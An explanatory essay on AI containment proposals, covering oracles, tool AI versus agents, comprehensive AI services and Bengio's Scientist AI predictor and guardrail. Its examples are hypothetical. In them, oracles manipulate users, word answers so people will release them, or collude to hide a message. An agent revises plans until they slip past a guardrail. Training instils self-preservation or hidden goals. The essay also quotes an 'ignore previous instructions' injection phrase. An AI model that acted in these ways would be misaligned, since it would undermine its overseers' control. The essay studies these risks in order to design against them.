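Even if every capable agent ends up wanting something, people don't have to build agents. They could build AI systems that only supply information, and people could decide how to act on it. Researchers proposed several versions of this idea between 2012 and 2019. An oracle is an AI system restricted to answering questions. A tool AI computes and displays options, then leaves the choice and the action to people. Comprehensive AI services divide the work of one long-term agent among many systems with limited tasks. The objection to all of these proposals is that agents are more useful, so somebody will build them anyway.

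### Oracles

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses several ways of controlling an oracle. The oracle's developers keep it "in a box", with a channel for its answers but no robot arms, bank account or internet connection. The box restricts the oracle's actions but not its goals.

Suppose developers reward an oracle for being right and ask it every month to forecast the price of wheat. Forecasting would be much easier if the government fixed the price, so the oracle might word its answers to build support for price controls. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern lists this among the problems Bostrom raised in 2014. An oracle could make the world easier to predict by simplifying or controlling it, or it could manipulate its users into asking easy, useless questions.

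*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately assumes a worst case in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one answer it could give would eventually lead people to release it. The oracle will then give such an answer. Even perfect containment wouldn't prevent this, because the oracle's answers still have to reach people.

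### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Their main solution is the counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will ever read its answer. A random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the actual outcome and scores the oracle by comparing the hidden answer with it. In all other cases, the operators give the oracle a score of zero and shut it down before reading the answer.

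Suppose the device hides 1 per cent of its answers, and someone asks it how much profit a company will make. The company would make £6 million if nobody saw a forecast. A published forecast influences investors and customers, so in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example the profit becomes 70 per cent of that £6 million plus 60 per cent of the forecast. Publishing a forecast of £6 million therefore leads to a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = £7.8 million.

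An ordinary oracle, which gets a score for every published answer, can do better by finding the forecast that makes itself true. That forecast, o, satisfies o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o, so it is £10.5 million. Let the score be 100 minus the square of the error (in millions):

| Forecast | Profit if published | Ordinary oracle's score | Profit if hidden | Counterfactual oracle's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
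| 6 | 7.8 | 100 − 1.8² = 96.76 | 6 | 0.01 × 100 = 1.00 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 100 | 6 | 0.01 × (100 − 4.5²) ≈ 0.80 |

The ordinary oracle forecasts a profit of 10.5, and its forecast raises the company's profit to match. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, because it gets no reward for influencing investors. It also gets no reward for an answer that would persuade people to release it, since such an answer works only if someone reads it.

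In general, the oracle picks the answer o that maximizes the average of I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, S is the score, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. With a suitable scoring rule, such as the one in the table, the best answer is the average value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones, because it was forecasting what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. The network also learned only from the hidden cases, so with 1 per cent of answers hidden, an oracle would have to answer about 10,000 questions to get 100 scores it could learn from.

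*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. No arrow leads from the actual state of the world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change the world. A variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the hidden cases into the imagined world where the system plans, so users don't lose any real answers.

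### What a counterfactual oracle can't answer

A counterfactual oracle is well suited to forecasting danger. Suppose engineers ask an ordinary oracle whether a dam will fail this winter. If it predicts failure, they repair the dam and the prediction turns out to be false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about risks want self-negating predictions like this one, but an oracle designed to be accurate has a reason not to make them. A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody received a warning, which is what the engineers need to know.

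But the design can't handle questions whose correct answer depends on people reading it. A mayor might want to know how many residents will leave town after she publishes a flood forecast. The oracle can only predict how many would leave if nobody saw the forecast. Predicting the company's profit has the same problem. Both are self-affecting predictions, meaning that publishing them changes the probability of what they predict.

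The automatic system must also be able to check the answer without anyone reading it. For instance, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. The checking system must also resist manipulation, because it reads the hidden answers.

People also have to do without an answer when the device hides it. If they then ask a second oracle the same question, the first may predict that they will. It will then forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, so an oracle's answer can again influence the outcome being forecast.

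### Restricting the list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. Its designers must reward each answer separately. Otherwise, the oracle might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but together form a dangerous message.

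Two oracles could do the same thing together. Suppose people think any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if the people asking can check and reward the first half before requesting the second. If they can only check the whole answer, both oracles gain if the two halves combine into a message that leads to the oracles' release.

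Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one can judge matters that are hard to define. A foundation could ask which of fifty research projects to fund, then fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. It would reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if the comparison was a matter of opinion. But people always see the answer, so the oracle can still influence what it predicts. If it names the share that will rise most this week, investors may buy that share and make the prediction true.

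Both designs assume an oracle that seeks reward, and prevent it from getting more by manipulating people. Scientist AI, a later proposal by Bengio and colleagues, aims instead to train a predictor that has no preferences about outcomes.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought writers on AI risk had overlooked the simpler option of building tools instead of agents. His 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's institute, part of which another writer reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses the example of Google Maps. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings and get another. The program isn't trying to get anyone to take a particular route, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

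In Karnofsky's account, an agent first calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given its data, and then carries out that action. A tool performs the same calculation but displays the result, along with the likely consequences and other good options. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky notes that practically all existing software could run this way, and he concludes that a tool should be "our default picture" of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, would work.

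He thought people who discussed oracles usually imagined an agent trapped in a box. A tool isn't trapped, because it has no motivations. He expected people to be able to see a tool's reasoning without fearing that it was misleading them.

One objection was that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool could treat its data as fixed and, if it needed more, recommend what to collect and why. Another objection was that an AI able to improve its own program would become an agent. He replied that people could run a tool through a set number of improvements and get a better tool at the end.

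### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought the instruction to display the result hid much of the difficulty. Suppose a chess computer recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why. The full reason is a search through billions of possible continuations, too many for anyone to read. A tool that recommended a DNA sequence as a cancer treatment would be even harder to check. The tool therefore has to choose what to show. If it chooses explanations for their effect on the user's beliefs, it is selecting outputs by their effects, much as an agent would.

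A tool's choice of answer can go badly wrong if its designers measure success carelessly. In one example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that he is certain to die soon, he kills himself in despair, and the tool counts this as a free cure because the disease is gone.

*What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* defends tools against this example. A well-designed tool would choose its answer separately from how to present it, so it wouldn't pick a presentation to make the answer come true. Google Maps can find the fastest route with one calculation and draw it with a fixed display that ignores how the driver will react. This defence is convincing when a standard display can convey everything the user needs, but less so for a complicated plan, where somebody or something has to decide which of a thousand details to mention.

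Yudkowsky also doubted that a powerful tool could simply score every option. Computer scientists needed decades to write a program that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. To improve on human solutions to such problems, he argued, a tool would have to do original research and write new programs. Its designers would have to understand its internal planning almost as well as an agent's designers would, so they would need much the same safety expertise.

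He also didn't accept that software normally waits for approval. A computer doesn't ask its owner before reallocating memory, and a car doesn't suggest stability control to a driver who is already skidding. Programmers make software ask for human approval when it is worth the trouble, and often it isn't.

Even a tool with no hidden motive might advise its user to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a user who requests the best plan that his resources allow. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most effective of them. A shipping company that asks for the cheapest way to run its fleet might therefore get the honest answer that it should let the AI run the fleet.

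### Comprehensive AI services

In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed thinking about advanced AI as a large collection of services. For example, a country building a railway might use one service to survey the land, another to design the bridges, a third to look for mistakes in the designs, and a fourth to estimate the costs. Each has a bounded task and finishes when it delivers the result. People decide what to do next, and no single AI system spends ten years trying to get the railway built.

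This proposal allows AI systems to act. A factory robot that repeats a learned movement counts as a service, even if developers trained it by reinforcement learning. Drexler was arguing against a single agent that can learn any task and optimizes the world for a long-term goal. He didn't dismiss the dangers of such agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

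The proposal also allows for Soares's claim that long tasks require steering towards a result, since people could steer the railway project while each service handles a part short enough not to need a long-term goal. But passing work between services takes time and loses information. If the surveying service finds soft ground, somebody has to notice that this affects the bridge, the budget and the timetable. A railway company could save effort by adding a program that passes results between services and decides which to run next. The whole system might then steer towards a finished railway, even if none of the services did.

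### Why tools might lose to agents

Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. Agents are worth more because they don't have to wait for people, and they become more intelligent because they can choose their own data and computation.

The economic argument is partly that human review accounts for more of the delay as AI gets faster. If an AI takes ten hours to prepare a decision and a person takes one hour to review it, removing the person shortens the process by only 9 per cent. If a better AI prepares the decision in one minute, removing the person shortens the process by 98 per cent. In high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, a firm that waited for human approval could hardly compete.

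People who check an AI's suggestions may also come to do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", human players team up with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, they picked among moves the programs suggested. By around 2007, as Gwern tells it, teams were increasingly winning because a human on the opposing team had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. And people mostly want results rather than advice. Drivers ask for directions in order to arrive somewhere, so a car that drives them there is better still.

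Gwern's second argument is that a system can learn from less data if it chooses that data itself. This is less obvious than the first, because answering questions doesn't seem to require action. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which an alloy fails, to within one degree, in a range of 1,000 degrees. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of 1,000 tests. If the laboratory instead chooses each test based on the previous result, it can start in the middle and halve the range every time, so it needs only ten tests, about a hundredth as many.

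Similar choices help at every stage of machine learning. A model can spend more computation on the hard parts of a problem, or choose to train on cat photos when almost all its training photos are of dogs. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in a fixed set of human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, where its own moves led to positions that had not appeared in any human game.

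A system that learns only from records of experts at work will have few examples of the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. Even if it has no harmful motives, it may give terrible advice in an unfamiliar emergency.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, so it doesn't show that an agent that can behave like a tool will do so when its operators want it to.

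### Replies to Gwern

Much of what Gwern counts as action is harmless. Choosing the next training photo is very different from running a company. Developers could allow many such choices during training without letting the system act in the outside world. So Gwern's argument shows that useful systems will make choices, but not that they need an open-ended goal or broad powers.

Drexler's proposal also avoids part of the argument. One service can select data, another can design better neural networks, and a third can test them. The collection becomes more intelligent without any single agent improving itself. A sympathetic critic accepted this reply but still expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services, which would favour more unified systems.

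The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that agents are useful and that people needn't always stay in the loop, but he thinks most of the intelligence will come from large models that learn to predict fixed data. He describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter attached. By his account, training the predictor took 99.9 per cent of the computation, and turning it into a chatbot took the rest.

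Barak's point explains how a model can learn so much without choosing any of its data, which Gwern's essay doesn't lead one to expect. But his percentage describes a 2022 model, and developers have since come to rely far more on reinforcement learning. A predictor can also supply an agent's skills, because so much of its training text describes people pursuing goals. Within a few weeks of OpenAI offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous.

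### How the forecasts turned out

ChatGPT and its early rivals looked much like the tools that Karnofsky had predicted. They displayed text, which people could use or ignore. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), a contributor credited him with more or less foreseeing this, but thought Gwern's prediction was ultimately proving more accurate, because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could. Another observer that year thought both had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than believers in tools expected but was still "extremely non-agentic".

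A third observer said he would be very surprised, and proved wrong, if in another five years the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions on their own, unless this was because people had agreed to slow the development of agents.

By 2026 those systems could take long series of actions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Other runs found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted fixes. No person could usefully approve each step of work on that scale. These are showcase projects, so they don't show how much everyday AI use is still question answering.

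Such projects are also expensive, but they may soon become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold each year. If that continued, a run that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years. The human reviewer would then be the expensive part of many more tasks, and Gwern expects people to remove the reviewer when that happens.

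The companies' choices also support his view. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says companies are developing agents because agents make business sense and users want them. Yudkowsky and Soares are committed critics of the idea that AI will remain a tool, but their explanation fits the products that companies now sell.

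Gwern's economic forecast has therefore held up well, but the forecast about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models got their broad knowledge mainly from pretraining on fixed text, as Barak emphasizes. Reinforcement learning then improved them with data from their own attempts, which is closer to what Gwern had in mind.

Drexler's record is also mixed. By Gwern's summary, he predicted that narrow tools would win economically, but the leading products are general models that write essays, translate and repair software. His view of AI work as bounded tasks has held up better, since both projects above had a definite task and an end.

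Karnofsky was right that developers could separate calculating an action from carrying it out. The same language model can answer questions in a chat window or run commands in a scaffold. But this has made tools easy to convert into agents, and the default he predicted lasted only a few years. He had considered that people might build agents in a race for power, and thought the right response would be security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones. His mistake about the market doesn't show that tools are as dangerous as agents, but it does mean that people who want AI to remain a tool can't rely on competition to keep it one. They would have to get developers to agree on it or governments to require it.

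## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

Even if every developer agreed to build only tools, training could give a tool goals that nobody intended. Scientist AI, a design led by Yoshua Bengio, is meant to prevent such goals from forming. Its central component is a predictor, which estimates how probable statements are without choosing its answers for their effects. Ordinary program code, which people can read, then determines how the estimates are used.

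In the 2025 version of the design, Bengio and colleagues divided the work between a world model, which would produce theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, which would use those theories to answer questions. They compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although playing it well takes a large neural network. The inference machine would average over all the plausible theories. Suppose two equally simple theories explain the results of a drug trial equally well, but one predicts a 40 per cent chance of liver damage and the other predicts none. A system that used only the second theory would predict no liver damage, while one that averaged the two would report a 20 per cent chance.

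*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the predictor and argues that training is very unlikely to make it dangerous. The paper's main concern is implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that emerges from training without any designer specifying it. The paper traces this to two common training methods. A model that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them, which favours answers that influence people. Bengio and colleagues call their predictor "disinterested" because its training is meant to give it no stake in the effects of its predictions.

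### Keeping claims apart from facts

Before training, a program rewrites the data as factual observations and communication acts, a step Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Most ordinary text becomes a communication act, which records that somebody said something, along with the source, place of publication and date.

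Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company's claim that its product is safe. The rewritten record states that Company X made this claim on a particular date, which is true even if the product is dangerous. Whether the product is safe is a separate question, which the predictor has to answer from all the evidence.

The same method works for text that is neither true nor false. "Hello!" isn't a claim, but the statement that a certain person said it is true or false. A command such as "ignore previous instructions" also becomes a report of what somebody wrote. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that an AI will read, but they haven't tested it.

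### Estimating whether a claim is true

The predictor is a neural network that takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior, Pₙ(y | x), which is the probability obtained by updating prior beliefs on all n records in the training data. The prior favours simple explanations. In the 2025 proposal, each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves its prior probability.

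Suppose the company's product is an electric heater. The following numbers are invented. Of all such heaters, 80 per cent are safe. A company with a safe heater says so 99 per cent of the time, but a company with an unsafe one also calls it safe 90 per cent of the time. After the company's statement, the probability that the heater is safe is

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.81

The statement barely changes the probability, because the company would probably have made it whether or not the heater was safe. Now suppose a testing laboratory reports that the heater overheats. Laboratories report this about 2 per cent of safe heaters and 60 per cent of unsafe ones. If the laboratory reached its result independently of the company, the probability that the heater is safe falls to about 0.13. The laboratory's report is also only a statement, but it is much stronger evidence than the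 company's because it depends much more on whether the heater is safe.

A model that imitates text would instead estimate how people usually continue a sentence about the heater. If most pages about the heater were advertisements, it would probably continue with praise. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train the predictor from scratch on rewritten data rather than build it from an existing language model. Their training objective would reach zero only when every answer equals the posterior.

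They call such a predictor honest, meaning that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the network's limits, and not on the effects those answers might have. An honest predictor can still be wrong. If the only laboratory that tested the heater made a mistake, the posterior will be misleading, and so will the predictor's answers.

### Proposing hidden causes

The data may contain no record that settles whether the heater is safe, so training needs another way to teach the predictor about it. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes hidden causes for what the records contain. For the company's statement, it might propose that the company had tested the heater thoroughly, or that the company feared a recall. Whenever somebody makes a claim, the Explainer must also propose that the claim is true. The predictor estimates how probable each proposed cause is, and training adjusts those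 estimates according to how well they help explain the records.

Bengio and colleagues expect facts about the world to be favored as explanations, because one fact can account for many records. If the heater overheats, that would explain the laboratory's report, customer complaints in three languages and an entry in a fire brigade's log. A theory that mentions only what people say would need a separate explanation for each record, making it longer and so giving it a lower prior probability.

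The Explainer also helps after training. The predictor can answer a question directly, which is fast but may be unreliable on unfamiliar subjects. The system can also answer more slowly, by having the Explainer propose several sets of hidden causes and averaging the predictor's answers over them. Bengio and colleagues compare this to judging a mathematical conjecture with the help of a proof sketch. The system can show users the causes it considered, so a retailer could see that the low estimate for the heater came mainly from the laboratory's report. A convincing explanation that didn't support the answer should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes.

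### Deciding what to release

The predictor only returns probabilities. A scaffold of ordinary code sends it questions, and a guardrail checks each answer or action before it takes effect. The scaffold can also search for documents or run other programs, but any document it finds must be rewritten in the same way as the training data before the predictor receives it.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to manage its stock, and the agent proposes sending a heater to 10,000 customers. The designers have specified a harm to avoid, such as a serious fire in a customer's home. The scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of this harm with and without the shipment. The guardrail converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks the shipment if it would raise the log-odds of the harm by at least a set amount.

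With invented numbers, let the probability of a fire be 1 per cent without the shipment and 5 per cent with it. The log-odds rise by

ln(0.05 / 0.95) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 1.65

If the threshold is 0.5, the guardrail blocks the shipment. If the shipment raised the probability only to 1.1 per cent, the log-odds would rise by about 0.10 and the guardrail would allow it.

The same check applies to the predictor's own answers. A customer who asks about the heater would get the estimate of 0.13, because releasing this warning makes a fire less likely. But in this comparison, withholding an answer counts as the cautious choice, and it isn't always. A hospital that asks whether a patient is having an allergic reaction may be worse off with no answer than with an imperfect one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis.

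The scaffold also handles predictions that affect their own outcomes. The predictor estimates what would follow from each possible forecast, and the scaffold looks for one that would still be right after publication. In the earlier example of a company's profit, that forecast is £10.5 million, which an ordinary oracle would also choose. But sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if published, so choosing between them amounts to choosing what will happen. Scientist AI makes that choice using written rules, such as preferring the forecast least likely to lead to harm. People can inspect those rules, but they couldn't easily inspect a preference inside a neural network.

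### Consequence-invariant training

The guardrail is meant to respond to the consequences of an answer, but training must not reward the predictor for them. Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant if nothing in it rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. This condition applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network and how developers choose among saved versions of it.

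| Reason for changing or choosing a predictor | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Its estimate that the heater is safe differs from what the training data support | Yes |
| Its estimate of the fires that a shipment would cause differs from what the training data support | Yes |
| Users liked its answers | No |
| Fires became rarer after it published its answers | No |
| Its forecasts proved more accurate than another version's once both were in use | No |

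The last row is strict, even though developers want accurate forecasts, because a predictor in use can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict, like the oracle that built support for price controls. The rule against rewarding fewer fires has a similar purpose. Fewer fires would be a good outcome, but selecting a predictor for producing good outcomes means selecting it for influencing people.

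The predictor may still predict consequences because its score depends only on how close its answer is to the posterior. The prior and the existing data fix the posterior, and publishing an answer can't change either. A predictor that estimates how many fires a shipment would cause gets the same score whether its answer leads to a thousand fires or none. Developers may later add what happened to a larger dataset, but they can use it only in a new training run, as ordinary evidence about the world.

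Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the condition. Take two possible futures that share the same past and are equally probable under the prior, such as heads and tails on a future coin toss. Let σ be an operation that swaps them everywhere, including in the questions put to the predictor. If ν gives the probability that training turns one predictor into another, then training is consequence-invariant when

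ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Training treats a predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way. A training rule that rewarded predictors for bringing about heads would break this condition, because after the swap it would have to reward them for bringing about tails.

In one example of this symmetry, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and published forecasts influence each step. Left and right are mirror images. If a predictor's answers respect this symmetry, it can't steer the marker to +5 from every starting point, because any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image.

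The protection is therefore incomplete, and it depends on how many such symmetries the world contains. It also applies to the training process, but a half-trained network will still make lopsided errors of its own. Bengio and colleagues show that the exact posterior has the symmetry, and they argue that an objective that rewards preferred outcomes would break it. But they haven't worked out exactly how the mathematical condition relates to the plain-language one, and they admit it is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

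### The safety bound

With unlimited computing power, the predictor would match the posterior. Any real predictor will contain errors, and some combinations of them could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. They measure this increase using the posterior's probabilities.

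They sort all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

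All the numbers in the table below are invented. They are based on the assumption that training can make dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as common within a band.

| Training loss | Dangerous share before training | Largest possible share after training | Probability that training ends in this band | Largest contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 in a billion | 2 in a million | 0.1 | 0.2 in a million |
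| Medium | 5 in a billion | 5 in a million | 0.3 | 1.5 in a million |
| Low | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0.6 | 0.6 in a million |

The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the sum of the last column, 2.3 in a million. The bound is simpler and more cautious because it treats every band as the worst one. Here R is 5 in a billion and C is 1,000, so the bound is 5 in a million. The bound holds because the true probability is an average over the bands, and an average can't exceed its largest value.

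If training could instead make dangerous predictors 100 million times as common, the bound would be 0.5. At 200 million times, it would reach 1, and the theorem would not rule anything out. So the theorem is useful only if both R and C are small.

### Why the two factors might be small

The case for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 initially healthy users, the chatbot might need the guardrail to pass 100 harmful messages to each of them, so the predictor would have to underestimate the danger 10,000 times. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

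Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But R may be much larger than the illustration suggests, because errors in a neural network often share a cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery never harms anyone might pass all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake. They would count such a predictor as dangerous and expect it to be rare at any given loss, but its rarity is much less obvious when the errors come from one shared mistake than when they come from 10,000 separate ones.

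They also support the argument with geometry. A predictor's errors on d questions form an arrow in a space with d dimensions. Suppose harm depends on m of those questions. If the arrow points in a random direction, the harmful part accounts for an average of m/d of its squared length. The chance that this part reaches a larger share v is at most

exp[−(d/2) × D], where D = v ln(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − m/d))

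For example, suppose the predictor answers 10,000 questions, 10 of which matter for the harm. The harmful part averages 0.1 per cent of the total. If the predictor becomes dangerous when that part reaches 1 per cent, the chance of this happening is below 3 in 10³¹. These numbers are also invented, and a real predictor would answer far more questions.

However, a network's errors on similar questions tend to be correlated rather than random. Bengio and colleagues accept that the protection could collapse if networks vary most easily in the harmful directions.

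Bengio and colleagues think C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training could still make them more common by accident. For instance, the adjustments that improve a network's medical forecasts might also make it underestimate a certain kind of danger. They suggest checking for such accidents by comparing predictors with the same loss to see whether anything training responds to, such as the size of its adjustments, also predicts which are dangerous.

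Both factors will be hard to measure. R concerns untrained networks, and hardly any untrained network predicts well by chance, so researchers can't generate random networks until they have enough good predictors to inspect. They can search for dangerous predictors at a particular loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but a search that found none wouldn't confirm it, because it could have missed them.

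### What is proved, assumed and argued

Much of the safety case therefore lies outside the theorem:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, on the assumption that C is finite |
| With more computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
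| The predictor understands statements as people intend them | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| A guardrail that used the exact posterior would keep total harm within the limit | Assumed |
| R and C are small for the harms that matter | Argued |

The assumption about total harm is demanding because many small risks can add up. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.05, well below the threshold of 0.5 in the heater example. If these increases add together, they raise a 1 per cent risk to about 60 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but they leave the details for later.

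They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. If the predictor approaches the posterior, and a guardrail using the posterior is safe enough, then the whole system is safe enough in the limit. This result requires no claim about how training treats dangerous predictors, but it applies only in the limit of an ideal training process, which developers will never reach.

### Objections to the accuracy of the predictor

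The guardrail depends on accurate estimates, and there are several reasons to doubt the predictor would provide them. One is that some claims may be neither true nor false. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues reply that their method doesn't need to settle this, since everyone can agree on whether a certain person said that torture is wrong. They promise accuracy only for statements that are true or false, and don't claim the predictor would discover moral truths.

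This is a good reply about the training data, but the guardrail still needs a definition of harm, which the designers have to write. The predictor can allow for several interpretations of it. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough because it affects only the guardrail, and nothing trains the predictor to get around it.

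Another objection is that the data contain few directly observed facts. Outside mathematics and science, nearly every record would be a communication act, so the predictor might learn to answer questions about heaters and chemical reactions but have little practice with subjects such as a politician's motives. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must always consider whether a claim is true, which gives the predictor practice on every subject people make claims about. They add that a hidden fact has to fit with translations, paraphrases, contradictions and measurements, so it should be hard for the predictor to attach the wrong meaning to it.

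The danger is that "the heater is safe" could come to mean something like "well-informed people would call the heater safe". The two would agree in nearly all cases, except when experts are mistaken or dishonest. Bengio and colleagues admit that skill with language doesn't guarantee the right meaning, and they propose tests. Researchers could ask whether a claim is true and whether people would make it, and check that the answers differ when they should. They could also check that rewording or translating a question doesn't change the answer.

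A system also can't calculate the posterior exactly for most questions. To infer from wet grass whether it rained, it has to consider every other possible cause, such as snow or a sprinkler. Just 20 possible causes, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy claims concern what happens as data and computing power grow, and that a system with limited resources should allow a margin for error and withhold answers when it is too uncertain.

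One proven result is reassuring. As training continues, it becomes vanishingly rare for the predictor to be much more confident than the posterior warrants, such as giving a probability above 95 per cent when the posterior is below 90 per cent. But the proof assumes that the predictor approaches the posterior, which a critic would question. It also doesn't establish how much computing power the predictor would need. A system that had to withhold most of its answers to difficult questions might be very safe, but few people would use it in place of an ordinary language model.

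Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor needn't know less than a language model, because rewriting the training data adds information about sources and removes nothing. People could recover a language model's next-word probabilities by asking the predictor how likely a given text is to continue with a particular word. The design could therefore express everything a language model can, but no one has yet tested whether it would learn as much from the same data and computing power.

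### What the safety case leaves out

Bengio and colleagues limit their case to the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, and they leave out misuse. The guardrail might withhold an answer that would help a poisoner, but the theorem doesn't cover people trying to get around the guardrail.

The safety case doesn't cover honest mistakes either. If nobody has yet connected the heater to any fires, the posterior probability that it causes them may be low, and a perfect predictor would let the shipment go ahead. A company could also try to corrupt the data by publishing thousands of false reviews. Recording the reviews as claims gives some protection, but the safety case assumes that nobody has designed the data or the prior to produce a harmful result.

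The case also doesn't cover an agent built on top of the predictor. The shop's stock-management agent has goals even if the predictor that checks its plans has none. If the agent keeps revising its plan until one passes, it is in effect searching for the predictor's mistakes. Several predictors working together would also need a new analysis. Whether a predictor could turn into an agent in less obvious ways is a separate dispute.

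The Explainer also doesn't help with knowledge that is encoded in the network but never expressed as statements. An inner optimizer, a process inside the network that searches for ways to reach its own goal, could in principle give sensible explanations and still distort the estimates that affect safety. Bengio and colleagues answer that it would have to distort many of these estimates in a coordinated way, so they rely on the argument that predictors that do this are rare.

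The proposal's most practical omission is an algorithm for rewriting a large part of the internet into the form it specifies. Errors in the rewriting would be serious. If the program recorded the company's claim as a factual observation, the predictor would learn that the heater is safe instead of weighing the claim against the laboratory's report. Bengio and colleagues recommend checks for suspicious records and more caution where the data are uncertain.

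### LawZero's work so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. The organisation began at Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded. *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine article from Be Giant, reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, but doesn't specify US or Canadian dollars. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also thank the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures and the Future of Life Institute, among others, for their support.

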